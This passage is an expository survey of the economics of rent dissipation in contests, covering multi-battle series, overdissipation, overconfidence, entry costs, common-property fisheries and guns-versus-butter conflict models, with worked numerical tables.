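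Suppose A and B fight a best-of-three series for a prize of 100, and each battle is a lottery contest. At one win each, the third battle is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each player spends 25 and expects to gain 25. If A leads by one win to none, A gets 100 by winning the next battle and expects 25 after losing it, so its stake in that battle is 75. B expects 25 after winning and nothing after losing, so its stake is 25. Working backwards gives these values:

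| Score | Stakes in the next battle | Outlays | Leader's chance in the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 65.6 and 65.6 | 16.4 and 16.4 | |
| 1–0 | 75 and 25 | 14.1 and 4.7 | 0.75 |
| 1–1 | 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | |

A lucky win in the first battle therefore makes two equal players unequal. Both then spend less, and the winner of the first battle takes the series 87.5 percent of the time. Economists call this the discouragement effect too, although here the inequality arises during the contest. Together, the players spend an average of 64.1 in a best-of-three series, compared with 50 in a single battle. In a best-of-five series they spend slightly less, 63.8, even though more battles are possible. This is because the loser of the first battle has less than a 10 percent chance of winning the longer series, and more than half of the expected spending takes place in that battle.

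*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, by Deng, Fu, Li and Wu, cites Klumpp and Polborn, who use this effect to explain why an early primary such as New Hampshire's matters so much. It also mentions remedies from earlier work, such as smaller prizes for winning individual battles.

A discouraged player doesn't always give up. In a tug-of-war, the first player to get a fixed number of wins ahead takes the prize. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* finds that when each battle is a Tullock contest, both players keep spending until the end. The lead can change hands because luck affects every battle. This result does not hold when each battle is an all-pay auction.

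### An upper bound on dissipation

Deng and colleagues ask whether a long enough series of battles can push total spending up to the full value of the prize. They prove that total expected spending is always less than 1 − φᴸ of the prize's value, where L is the smallest number of battles that can end the contest. φ is the fraction of its stake that each player keeps when both have the same stake in a battle. In a lottery contest, φ is one quarter.

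Before any battle, the players' combined expected gain is at least a quarter of what it will be afterwards, whoever wins. If the shortest route to the end takes L battles, the combined gain at the end of that route is the whole prize, so at the start it must be at least 1/4ᴸ of the prize. A best-of-three series can end after two battles, so its players keep at least one sixteenth of the prize between them and spend less than 94 percent of it.

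The bound approaches 100 percent as L grows, but in many contests actual spending doesn't. The table applies the model to a prize of 100 with lottery battles:

| Rule for winning | Fewest battles | Upper bound | Expected total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battle | 1 | 75 | 50 |
| Best of three | 2 | 93.8 | 64.1 |
| Best of five | 3 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
| Lead by two | 2 | 93.8 | 62.8 |
| Lead by three | 3 | 98.4 | 63.2 |
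| Two wins in a row | 2 | 93.8 | 68.4 |
| Three wins in a row | 3 | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Four wins in a row | 4 | 99.6 | 83.8 |

Deng and colleagues explain the difference with a property they call exchangeability, which means that only the number of past wins matters, not their order. In a best-of-five series, a win followed by a loss leaves a player in the same position as a loss followed by a win. An early victory therefore keeps its full value however many battles follow. In a tug-of-war that takes a lead of three or more to win, a player who is two ahead has about 44 times as much at stake in the next battle as the rival, and wins it 98 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues prove that as symmetric exchangeable contests get longer, spending stays below a fixed limit that is less than the full prize.

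Requiring consecutive wins breaks exchangeability, because one defeat erases the leader's progress. When two wins in a row decide the contest, a player who has just won has only twice as much at stake as its rival. The ratio is 4.4 in a tug-of-war that requires a lead of two. A trailing player who wins the next battle takes the lead under the consecutive rule but only draws level in the tug-of-war. As the required streak gets longer, spending approaches the full value of the prize.

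### The iterated incumbency contest

Deng and colleagues prove that almost full dissipation occurs if and only if a contest has a property they call transient dominance, meaning that each player almost certainly passes through a position from which it expects to gain almost nothing. Before reaching that position, a player spends but receives no prize, so its expected payoff at the start must also be close to zero. If this is true of both players, their spending uses up nearly the whole prize.

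Their main example is the iterated incumbency contest. A coin toss decides which of two firms starts as the incumbent. In each round there is some chance of a shock, such as a new technology, that lets the challenger fight for the incumbent's position. The incumbent has an advantage in that fight. For instance, it may need to win only one battle, while the challenger must win several before the incumbent wins any. The incumbent after the last round receives the prize.

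Suppose a shock occurs every round, the challenger needs two wins and each battle is a lottery contest. With one round, the firms spend 31 percent of the prize on average. This rises to 80 percent with five rounds and 90 percent with ten, and approaches 91 percent with more. The incumbent spends to avoid becoming the challenger, and the challenger spends because it may later have the incumbent's advantage.

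If the challenger needs three wins, the limit rises to 99.8 percent, but spending approaches it much more slowly because the incumbent rarely loses its position. The firms spend 26 percent of the prize over ten rounds and 95 percent over a hundred. A large advantage therefore leads them to spend almost the whole prize only if the contest lasts long enough for the advantage to change hands.

Deng and colleagues suggest that this pattern fits industries in which new technology repeatedly displaces the leader, as digital imaging did to Kodak, and species that must keep adapting to survive. They offer these as illustrations and do not estimate how much of any real prize the competitors used up. Anyone applying the model would need to know how often the leader changes before the prize is awarded.

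## Can total spending exceed the value of the prize?

Total spending can exceed the value of the prize (overdissipation) in a single contest. This cannot happen on average if players care only about their own payoffs, judge their chances correctly and can stay out without penalty, because a player who expects to lose money by competing can spend nothing instead. Overdissipation on average therefore requires something that keeps players competing anyway, such as spite, overconfidence or a penalty for staying out.

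### Tullock's claim and its flaw

For n equal players, the equilibrium formula gives total spending of r(n − 1)/n times the prize. In 1980 Tullock applied it to values of r above n/(n − 1), where total spending exceeds the prize. If two firms compete for a licence worth 100 and r is 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each, or 150 in total.

If both firms spend 75, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, so each expects to lose 25. The formula comes from setting the gain from one more unit of spending equal to its cost, which here finds only a local peak. Against a rival that spends 75, a firm loses 25 on average by spending 75, compared with 26.1 by spending 60 and 26.7 by spending 90. But it would do better still by spending nothing, since it would then lose nothing.

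Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, note that every player can get a payoff of zero by spending zero, so nobody's expected payoff can be negative in equilibrium. The players' expected payoffs add up to the prize minus their expected total spending, so their expected total spending cannot exceed the prize.

The original result surprised Tullock too. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries's *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* quotes him as saying "I astonished myself" and reports that the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected his 1980 paper on the grounds that a competitive market could not behave that way. When experiments with two players and r = 3 did not produce overdissipation on average, Tullock concluded that the subjects did not understand the game.

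The wrong formula also led researchers to misread experimental results. In 1989, Millner and Pratt ran contests with r = 3 and compared the results with a predicted total of 150 percent of the prize. Their subjects spent 84 percent, which looked like a large shortfall. Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, point out that the prediction should have been 100 percent.

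### What replaces the formula

When r is above 2, two equal firms have no equilibrium in fixed outlays, so they must randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries solved this case in 1994. In the symmetric equilibrium each player has an expected payoff of zero, so together the players spend the full value of the prize on average, and no equilibrium has a higher average. For two players and a prize of 100:

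| r | Total from Tullock's formula | Expected total in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 250 | 100 |
| All-pay auction | Unlimited | 100 |

Baye and colleagues note that, with more players, a similar proof covers every r above n/(n − 1). Other equilibria may exist. If three firms compete at r = 1.8, the formula gives 40 each, or 120 in total. In one equilibrium, all three randomise and their combined spending averages 100. In another, two firms spend 45 each and the third stays out because it would lose money if it joined.

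The all-pay auction shows most clearly why expected payoffs fall to zero. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that in the only symmetric equilibrium with n players, each player spends no more than x with probability (x/V)^(1/(n − 1)), where V is the value of the prize. A player that spends x must beat all n − 1 rivals, and the product of their probabilities is x/V. The player's expected winnings are therefore x, the same as its outlay, so every outlay between 0 and V has an expected payoff of zero.

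Two players, rather than the many competitors Posner assumed, are enough for total spending to equal the value of the prize on average. If some potential players stay out, the active ones still spend that much on average. Hillman and Samet therefore argue that the size of a rent can measure its social cost even where only a few insiders can compete for it. That inference requires a sufficiently decisive contest. With two equal players, r must be at least 2, and in a lottery contest their total spending is only half the prize's value.

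A minimum outlay slightly lowers average total spending. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and must each spend either nothing or at least 10. Each then spends nothing 10 percent of the time. Both spend nothing 1 percent of the time, and nobody gets the prize, so average total spending is 99. With very many players, it approaches 90, which falls short of the prize by the minimum outlay.

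### How often the realised total exceeds the prize

Total spending can exceed a prize worth 100 even when it averages 100. In the all-pay auction with two players, each player's spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so the total exceeds 100 half the time. When it does, it averages 133. For example, if one player spends 70 and the other 50, the winner gains 30 and the loser loses 50, so together they are 20 worse off than if they had not competed.

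Baye and colleagues find that the probability of overdissipation falls from 0.50 with two players to 0.44 as their number grows without limit. The probabilities in between follow from Hillman and Samet's distribution:

| Players | Average outlay of each | Probability that the total exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 0.44 |

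The probability that total spending exceeds 100 falls below one half because spending becomes more uneven across players. With ten players, each spends less than 1 about 60 percent of the time and occasionally spends a great deal. The total is therefore below 100 more often than not, but totals above 100 are, on average, further from it.

Potters and colleagues tested the two-player case with a prize of 13 points. The predicted probability that the two bids would total more than the prize was 0.39 instead of 0.50, because subjects could bid only whole points. The total exceeded the prize in 38 percent of the contests. So a single contest in which rivals spent more than the prize was worth is no evidence that any of them miscalculated.

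Overdissipation can also occur by chance in a lottery contest if players don't know how many rivals they face. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) uses a formula from Lim and Matros for this case. Suppose that each of five firms has an even chance of being able to bid for a licence worth 100. A firm that can bid spends 20.3, because it expects two rivals on average. About 3 percent of the time all five firms bid and spend a total of 101.4, though average total spending is only 50.7.

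### Selection on relative payoff

A player can avoid a loss by spending nothing, but may then earn less than its rivals. This matters when survival depends on relative payoffs, for example if the least profitable firms close or managers copy the most profitable ones.

Evolutionary game theorists study such cases by asking which behaviour can resist invasion. Suppose all n players in a contest spend the same amount, and then one of them, a mutant, switches to a different amount. The original amount is evolutionarily stable if the mutant always gets a lower payoff than the others. Mark Schaffer proposed this definition for small populations in 1988, adapting one by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price.

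The stable outlay follows from a small change to the usual calculation. If the mutant wins with probability p and spends x, its expected payoff is pV − x. The other n − 1 players share the remaining probability, so each has expected winnings of (1 − p)V/(n − 1). The mutant's lead over them is therefore

pV − x − (1 − p)V/(n − 1) + a constant = p × nV/(n − 1) − x + another constant.

The constants depend only on the others' outlay. A player that maximises its lead thus behaves like an ordinary player competing for a prize of nV/(n − 1). Putting this larger prize into the equilibrium formula gives

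total outlay = r × (n − 1)/n × nV/(n − 1) = rV.

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) showed in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* that total outlay equals the prize in a lottery contest and exceeds it whenever r is above 1, whatever the number of players. A stable fixed outlay exists as long as r is at most n/(n − 1), the same limit as for the symmetric Nash equilibrium in fixed outlays.

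Biologists call behaviour spite if it harms the actor but harms others more. In a two-player lottery contest for 100, the Nash outlay is 25 each. If one firm doubles its outlay to 50, its expected payoff falls from 25 to 16.7, but its rival's falls further, from 25 to 8.3. At the evolutionarily stable outlay of 50 each, both firms expect to gain nothing. A firm that cut back to 25 would raise its own expected payoff to 8.3, but its rival's would rise to 16.7.

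At r = 1.5, each of the two firms spends 75 and expects to lose 25. If one spent nothing, it would lose nothing, but its rival would win for certain and gain 25, so selection would favour the rival.

When there are many players, hurting one rival does little to improve a player's relative position. Each player's spending then approaches the Nash equilibrium level, so strong spite tends to occur in small groups.

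### Is it really overdissipation?

Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, argues that V is the wrong amount to compare with rV. In nature, resources are limited, so whatever the winner takes is no longer available to the losers. Leininger models this as a transfer contest, in which the losers supply the winner's prize in equal parts. Each loser gives up V/(n − 1), so the difference between winning and losing is V + V/(n − 1), or nV/(n − 1), which Leininger calls the transfer value. This equals the enlarged prize found by calculating relative payoffs, so ordinary selfish players in a transfer contest spend exactly as much as evolution would select in a contest for V.

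The table compares the totals for a prize of 100 and r = 1.1:

| Players | Nash total | Evolutionarily stable total | Transfer value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 110 | 150 |
| 10 | 99 | 110 | 111.1 |

The stable total is above the prize in every row but never above the transfer value. Leininger proves that this holds for every r, including the all-pay auction. In that auction, each of two players is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 200, and their total averages 200, which equals the transfer value. Leininger therefore considers the debate about overdissipation somewhat contrived.

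The equivalence explains the players' behaviour well, but the transfer value is a poor measure of waste because it measures what one player has at stake rather than what the players have to divide. Suppose that two firms fight over a policy that takes 100 from the loser and gives it to the winner, with r = 1.5. Each firm has 200 at stake, the difference between gaining 100 and losing 100, and spends 75. Their total spending of 150 is less than 200, but the firms together are still 150 poorer because the 100 only changes hands.

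Transfer contests also produce overdissipation without spite or evolution, because a player who stays out still loses money. Each firm in this example has an expected payoff of −75, but a firm that spent nothing would be certain to lose the policy fight and pay 100. Leininger's own example is a protectionist policy, under which the losing group pays whether or not it resisted. When players cannot avoid a loss by staying out, the argument against Tullock's formula no longer limits spending to the amount transferred.

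### Overconfidence

A player may also enter a contest without realising that it should stay out. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) study players who each overestimate the impact of their own outlay by a factor λ (lambda) greater than 1. In a lottery contest, a player that spends x against a rival total of Y thinks its chance of winning is λx/(λx + Y). Each player knows the others are overconfident but believes its own estimate is right.

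Maximising the perceived payoff gives the condition λYV = (λx + Y)². If all n players are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)².

In the raffle, an overconfident player thinks that each unit of money buys λ tickets. This makes spending another unit seem more useful, but it also makes the player think it already holds enough tickets. Greater overconfidence raises spending while λ is below n − 1, where players think they will probably lose, and lowers it above that point. Spending peaks at λ = n − 1, where each player thinks its chance of winning is one half and spends a quarter of the prize's value.

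With two players, overconfidence therefore always reduces spending. At λ = 2, each spends 22.2 instead of 25. Four players can at most spend the whole prize, at λ = 3. Overdissipation requires more than four players and a λ within certain limits:

| Players | Total if λ = 1 | λ for which the total exceeds 100 | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | None | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.53 to 10.5 | 125 |
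| 10 | 90 | 1.14 to 70.9 | 250 |

Spending reaches the highest totals only if all ten players hold the absurd belief that they each have a 50 percent chance of winning. But mild overconfidence is enough to push their total spending past 100. At λ = 1.5, each player believes its chance is 14 percent when it is really 10 percent, and together they spend 122.

Each of the ten players believes its expected payoff is 2.0, when it is actually −2.2. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris guarantee participation with a condition that keeps perceived payoffs positive even at the highest outlay any player would choose. This condition is stricter than necessary for the lottery contest. It would exclude ten players with λ = 1.5, even though their perceived payoff in that contest, λ²V/(λ + n − 1)², is always positive.

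Overconfidence also attracts more competitors. Suppose that any firm can earn 4 elsewhere. With accurate beliefs, five firms enter a lottery contest for 100, and each spends 16 and expects to gain 4. If λ is 2, nine firms enter. Each still spends 16 and expects to gain 4, but total spending rises from 80 to 144 and each firm actually loses 4.9 on average.

A few rational players would not curb the others' spending. If five players with λ = 2 are already spending a total of 111, which is more than the prize is worth, rational players stay out, leaving only those who misjudge their chances.

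Whether two players together spend more than the prize is worth depends on what they misjudge. If both firms correctly judged their impact but thought that each unit of outlay cost them only 0.4, each would spend 62.5 for a prize of 100, for a total of 125. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that managers and politicians usually know the costs and the prize but are wrong about their prospects. On that view, overconfidence cannot explain such overspending by two players. Other theorists find that total spending can exceed the prize in large contests when people know their small chance of winning but give it too much weight.

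### Non-linear valuation of the prize

Spending can exceed the prize in money without exceeding what the prize is worth to the players. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, assume that players value what they receive separately from what it costs them to compete, and that each further unit received matters less. They apply this mainly to contests in which the players divide a prize Z. If a share of size z is worth v(z) to a player, and effort has a constant unit cost, total cost divided by the money value of the prize is

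(n − 1)/n × v′(Z/n),

where v′ is the value of one more unit. In the standard model v′ is always 1, and the ratio is the usual (n − 1)/n. If v′ falls from a high level towards zero, players overdissipate small prizes and underdissipate large ones.

For example, suppose that two players value a share z at 10√z. The formula then gives these results:

| Prize in money | Outlay of each | Total outlay | Dissipation in money | Value of each share to its owner |
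|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 177% | 14.1 |
| 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 100% | 25 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 35.4 | 35% | 70.7 |

Each player is willing to take part because its share is worth four times what it spends. More generally, if each further unit is worth less than the one before, a share of size z is worth at least z × v′(z), and a player spends only (n − 1)/n of z × v′(z). Total spending therefore never exceeds what the prize is worth to the players. This is why Dickson and colleagues call the overdissipation "observed", meaning what an outsider would calculate from the money value.

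They suggest that this pattern explains both why lobbyists appear to spend little on very large rents and why subjects in experiments often spend more than the small prizes are worth. The explanation requires the value of money to decline sharply over the few dollars at stake in a laboratory, which is hard to believe if v describes what people can buy. It is more plausible if v includes a satisfaction from winning that matters most when little money is at stake, as Dickson and colleagues also mention.

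### Convex costs and large contests

Convex costs, under which each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, lower total spending. If effort e costs eᵏ, a lottery contest in efforts is the same as a Tullock contest in outlays with r = 1/k, so quadratic costs keep total outlay below half the prize. Everyone takes part because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing.

Overconfidence can cause overdissipation even when costs are convex, if there are enough players. A player still spends most when it thinks its chance of winning is one half, but it spends at most r/4 of the prize. Overdissipation therefore requires more than 4/r players, which means at least nine with quadratic costs, compared with five with linear costs. If nine players with λ = 8 compete for a prize of 100, each spends 12.5, for a total of 112.5, and all of them expect to profit.

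Without such errors, a calculation that shows overdissipation in a large contest usually leaves out the option of not competing. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models contests with so many players that no individual affects the rest. Performance is partly random, a fixed fraction of the players can win, and the winners are those whose performance exceeds a cutoff. Players may also stay out.

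Suppose that half of all players can win 100 each, effort e costs e²/2, and performance is effort plus a random error that follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 2. If everyone chose the same effort, marginal gain would equal marginal cost at an effort of 12.5. That effort costs 78, but an even chance of 100 is worth only 50, so treating it as an equilibrium repeats Tullock's mistake. In equilibrium, enough players must stay out or make only token efforts to keep the average cost at or below 50.

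*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) points out that dissipation in Tullock contests with quadratic costs is at most half the prize, but finds that it approaches the whole prize in signalling tournaments with many candidates. In these tournaments, candidates spend resources on evidence of their ability, such as qualifications, and the strongest signal wins.

Suppose that each candidate knows only its own ability, every ability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a given signal costs a candidate of ability 0.5 twice as much as a candidate of ability 1. Abler candidates send stronger signals. With n candidates, each spends (n − 1)/n of its expected winnings, so ten candidates together spend 90 percent of the prize on average. If costs rise with the square of the signal, candidates send weaker signals but spend the same amount, because only the ranking matters. In a lottery contest with quadratic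 costs, ten players together spend 45 percent of the prize, because their chances depend on how much their efforts differ as well as on the ranking.

### Entry costs

The gap between the Tullock rate and full dissipation also shrinks when entering a contest is costly. Free entry alone does not close the gap. At r = 0.5, total spending on a prize of 100 approaches 50 as more firms enter, so the firms together still expect to gain about 50.

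Cornes and Hartley ask why more firms would not enter to share that gain. In their model, each firm decides whether to pay a fee before the contest begins, and firms keep entering until the next one would lose money. The table applies the model to a prize of 100:

| Fee | Entrants (r = 0.5) | Outlays + fees | Entrants (r = 1) | Outlays + fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 3 | 66.7 + 30 = 96.7 |
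| 1 | 50 | 49 + 50 = 99 | 10 | 90 + 10 = 100 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 49.9 + 50 = 99.9 | 31 | 96.8 + 3.1 = 99.9 |

As the fee falls towards zero, outlays and fees together approach the full prize in both cases. At r = 1, lobbying outlays account for almost all of this, and total fees approach zero. At r = 0.5, a lower fee attracts proportionately more entrants, so firms still pay about 50 in fees, half the total cost, which a count of lobbying expenses alone would miss.

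A high entry fee limits the number of competitors, but the fees and lobbying together can still use up nearly the whole prize. In a lottery contest for 100, a fee just below 25 limits entry to two firms, which spend 50 on lobbying and almost 50 on entry. Four firms competing at r = 0.5 spend only 37.5 on lobbying, but if the entry fee is what kept a fifth firm out, their fees bring the total to at least 85.5. A small number of competitors is therefore weak evidence of low waste unless something other than cost, such as a legal restriction, keeps the others out.

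Search can also use up the full value of a prize. Suppose a deposit is worth 100, each expedition to look for it costs 2, and exactly one expedition will find it, with equal chances for all. Expeditions keep setting out until there are 50, at a total cost of 100. Prospectors choose only whether to enter, so they cannot keep part of the rent by competing less intensely.

Inequality between contestants protects less of the rent than the two-player results might suggest. Cornes and Hartley show that when every type of firm is numerous and fees are small enough, typically only the most efficient type enters, and competition within that type uses up the rent. Much of the rent can survive, however, if only one contestant has the advantage. Suppose one insider's money counts four times as much as everyone else's in a lottery contest with no fees and a prize of 100. As the number of ordinary rivals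 grows, total spending approaches only 43.75. In that limit, the insider spends 18.75, wins three times in four and has an expected profit of 56.25.

Entry fees never lead rational firms to overdissipate, because firms can decline to enter. Under selection on relative payoff, firms can overdissipate, and with fees this no longer requires r to be above 1. Gu and colleagues prove that, for every value of r at which they find a stable outlay, some range of entry costs produces overdissipation. For example, with three firms, r = 0.75, a prize of 100 and a fee of 16.7, all three firms enter in the Nash equilibrium and spend 16.7 each on the contest, so the total including fees is 100. Under selection, each spends 25 on the contest, and the total is 125. A firm that stayed out would save money, but its rivals' chances of winning would improve enough to leave it with a lower payoff than theirs.

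## What changes when spending alters the size of the resource?

When spending changes the size of the resource, contestants usually still spend more than is best for them as a group, but they may respond to rivals differently. In a fishery where each extra boat lowers the average catch by the same amount, a fisher's optimal effort always falls as rivals fish more. In a lottery contest, spending can escalate steeply only if the prize stays about the same size however much the players spend.

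### One payoff for a prize and a commons

Suppose that a player puts in effort x at a cost of c per unit, all players together put in X, and the resource yields F(X). If players share the yield in proportion to their effort, each player's payoff is

(x/X) × F(X) − cx.

If F(X) is a constant V and c is 1, the model is the lottery contest. If F(X) is a catch of fish that depends on how many boats go out, the model describes a commons, a resource that anyone may use and nobody owns. Corchón models cooperative production in the same way, with labour as the effort and a share of output as the reward.

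Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, show that an extra unit of effort earns a fisher something between the average yield, F(X)/X, and the marginal yield, F′(X), which is what the unit adds to the total catch. A sole user receives only the marginal yield. A fisher with a tiny share receives almost the average yield, because most of the extra catch comes at the expense of others. For n equal players, the equilibrium condition is

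(n − 1)/n × F(X)/X + 1/n × F′(X) = c.

If total spending X produces a resource worth F(X) and each unit of X costs c, the players' joint profit is highest where F′(X) = c. Under open access, newcomers keep arriving until F(X)/X = c and nobody makes a profit. With a fixed prize V and a unit cost of 1, total spending is zero when joint profit is highest, (n − 1)V/n in the equilibrium with n players, and V under open access.

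Now let F(X) = 10X − X² and c = 2. The equilibrium total is then 8n/(n + 1).

| Fishers | Total effort | Total catch | Total profit | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 24.9 | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| Very many | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Three fishers together catch exactly as much as a single owner would, but they use 50% more effort. A very large number of fishers use twice the owner's effort in total and catch a third less than the owner would.

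The last row is the case Gordon (1954) analysed in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. Gordon argued that most problems people describe as depletion or overexploitation arise because "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, uses this analysis to argue against Garrett Hardin's better-known 1968 account. Hardin blamed population pressure on a limited resource, whereas Gordon attributed the problem to the fact that nobody can exclude anyone else. Karpoff adds that two users are enough to waste part of the value, as in the second row.

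If the ten fishers cooperated, each would earn 1.6 instead of 0.53, and the gap widens as more fishers join. Gros (2023) proves in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource* that for a broad class of commons, a typical user's profit shrinks with the square of the number of users, as it does in the lottery contest. A few users with unusually low costs can avoid this decline. In the fishery above, one fisher with a unit cost of 1 among very many with a unit cost of 2 would keep a profit of 1, while the others earned almost nothing.

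### Responding to rivals in a commons

If the rivals' total effort is Y, a fisher's payoff in this example is x(8 − x − Y), where x is the fisher's own effort, so its best effort is 4 − Y/2. The fisher cuts its effort by half a unit for each unit that rivals add, and stops fishing when Y reaches 8. Its best effort never rises with Y, even when it does nearly all the fishing.

The fishery differs from the lottery contest in how the average yield falls as total effort, X, grows. In both, an extra unit of effort earns the average yield but lowers the return on every unit the player has already committed. In the fishery, the average yield is 10 − X, so the loss on each existing unit is the same however much rivals fish, and their effort only makes fishing less rewarding. In the lottery contest, the prize, V, is fixed and the average yield is V/X, which falls more slowly as total spending grows.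 The loss on each existing unit therefore shrinks when rivals spend more, which is why a leading player may respond by spending more.

In the example, a user's best response falls throughout as rivals add effort, but Cornes and Hartley warn that this is not true of every shared-resource game. If the average yield curves enough, a dominant user may still add effort when others do.

A fisher who holds back gets only part of the benefit. If one of two fishers cuts its effort from 2.67 to 2, which is half the efficient total, the other raises its effort to 3, so total effort falls only from 5.33 to 5. The restrained fisher's profit drops from 7.1 to 6, and the other's rises to 9. Karpoff quotes two American fisheries biologists who saw the same problem among Alaskan salmon canners in 1919. They wrote that a canner's competitors "will thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he left to spawn.

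Better equipment for one user can also hurt the others. If one of the two fishers halves its unit cost to 1, it raises its effort to 3.33. The other cuts its effort to 2.33, and its profit falls from 7.1 to 5.4. Cornes and Hartley prove that when one active user becomes more productive, total effort rises and every other active user loses. By contrast, users gain from a uniform limit on effort that does not bind them, because it restrains the rest.

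### Prizes that grow with spending

In some contests, spending makes the prize larger. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, gives as examples research whose results spill over to competitors and a lottery that adds part of its ticket receipts to the prize. Chung shows that players in a lottery contest always spend too much, provided that the prize grows by less and less as total spending rises. This holds even though each player pays the full cost of spending that also benefits rivals, which might be expected to make them spend too little.

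With unit costs of 1, a player's payoff equals its share of the joint surplus, (x/X) × (F(X) − X). At the total that makes this surplus largest, a small extra outlay leaves the surplus almost unchanged but raises the player's share. Every player therefore wants to spend more. Chung's worked example has a prize of 2√X:

| Players | Total outlay | Prize | Joint surplus | Outlay ÷ prize | Surplus lost |
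|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.33 | 0.56 | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 0.19 | 95% | 81% |

The usual measure of rent dissipation is misleading here because it counts the outlay that created the prize as waste, and so gives a figure of 50 percent when nothing is wasted. Chung instead measures how much of the best attainable surplus the players lose, as in the last column.

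In this example, a player's best response still rises and then falls as rivals spend more, but the rise is small. A player with no rivals spends 1. As rivals' spending rises to 0.59, the player's best outlay rises to 1.19, and then it falls. The player responds to higher rival spending by spending more only while it supplies over two thirds of the total, compared with one half when the prize is fixed. Its response is never excessive. More generally, if the prize is proportional to Xᵃ, an excessive response is possible only when a is below one half.

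Overspending also requires shares that respond strongly enough to outlays. Chung shows that under Tullock's function, total outlay is efficient when r equals the ratio of cost to yield at the efficient point, and too low when r is smaller. That ratio is 1/2 in Chung's example and 8/24, or 1/3, in the fishery. If two fishers each received half of the catch regardless of their effort, their total effort would be 3 instead of the efficient 4.

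In research, the excess spending Chung describes need not be a social waste because, as Chung notes, innovators typically cannot capture the full value of what they discover. If the public also gained as much as the winner, the best total outlay in the example would be 4, and any finite number of competitors would spend too little.

### Guns and butter

Money spent on fighting may also reduce the resource because the players could have used that money for production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first economic model of this choice, in 1954, though the model had no discernible influence. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman later led a revival of the subject.

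In the basic model, each of two sides divides its resources between "guns" and "butter". One unit of resources makes one gun or one unit of butter. The sides then contest all the butter, and each side's share equals its share of the guns. Let R be their combined resources, x one side's guns and X the total number of guns. That side's payoff is

(x/X) × (R − X) = (x/X) × R − x.

The right-hand side is the payoff in a lottery contest for a prize of R. Although arming shrinks the prize, the hump-shaped response remains, because the side that arms loses only its share of the butter it could have made, and the other side loses the rest. A side's own resources do not appear in the formula and matter only if they are too small to produce the guns it wants.

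Each side therefore makes R/4 guns, if it can, whether it is rich or poor. The table shows three ways to divide resources of 200:

| Resources | Guns | Share of resources spent on guns | Total butter | Final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 50% and 50% | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 140 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 36% and 83% | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 175 and 25 | 45.7 and 25 | 26% and 100% | 129.3 | 83.6 and 45.7 |

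Hirshleifer called this pattern the paradox of power. The poorer side devotes a larger share of its means to fighting and narrows the gap, because it can gain more by taking goods than by making them, while the richer side would lose a lot of production by diverting resources to fighting. In the strong form (second row), both sides end with the same income. In the weak form (third row), the gap narrows but does not close.

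The poorer side can narrow the gap and still end up worse off. In the second row, it ends with 50, less than the 60 it could have produced and kept if property were secure. It does better than under secure property only in the third row, where its income rises from 25 to 45.7.

The more productive side can even end up poorer than its rival. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, but one makes four units of butter per unit of resources and the other makes only one. Under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas, the productive side makes 41.7 guns and the other makes 83.3, because the productive side gives up more butter for each gun. The less productive side then takes two thirds of the butter and ends with 166.7 units, while the productive side ends with 83.3. With secure property, the less productive side would have had 100 and the productive side 400. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this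 inverse relation between productivity and income in much of history, in which kings, lords and knights lived more by force than by production.

### When the paradox of power fails

The strong form requires the poorer side to have enough resources to produce the equilibrium number of guns. In the basic model, this means holding at least a quarter of the combined resources. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) shows that below such a threshold, the poorer side puts all its resources into guns and the richer side still has more guns.

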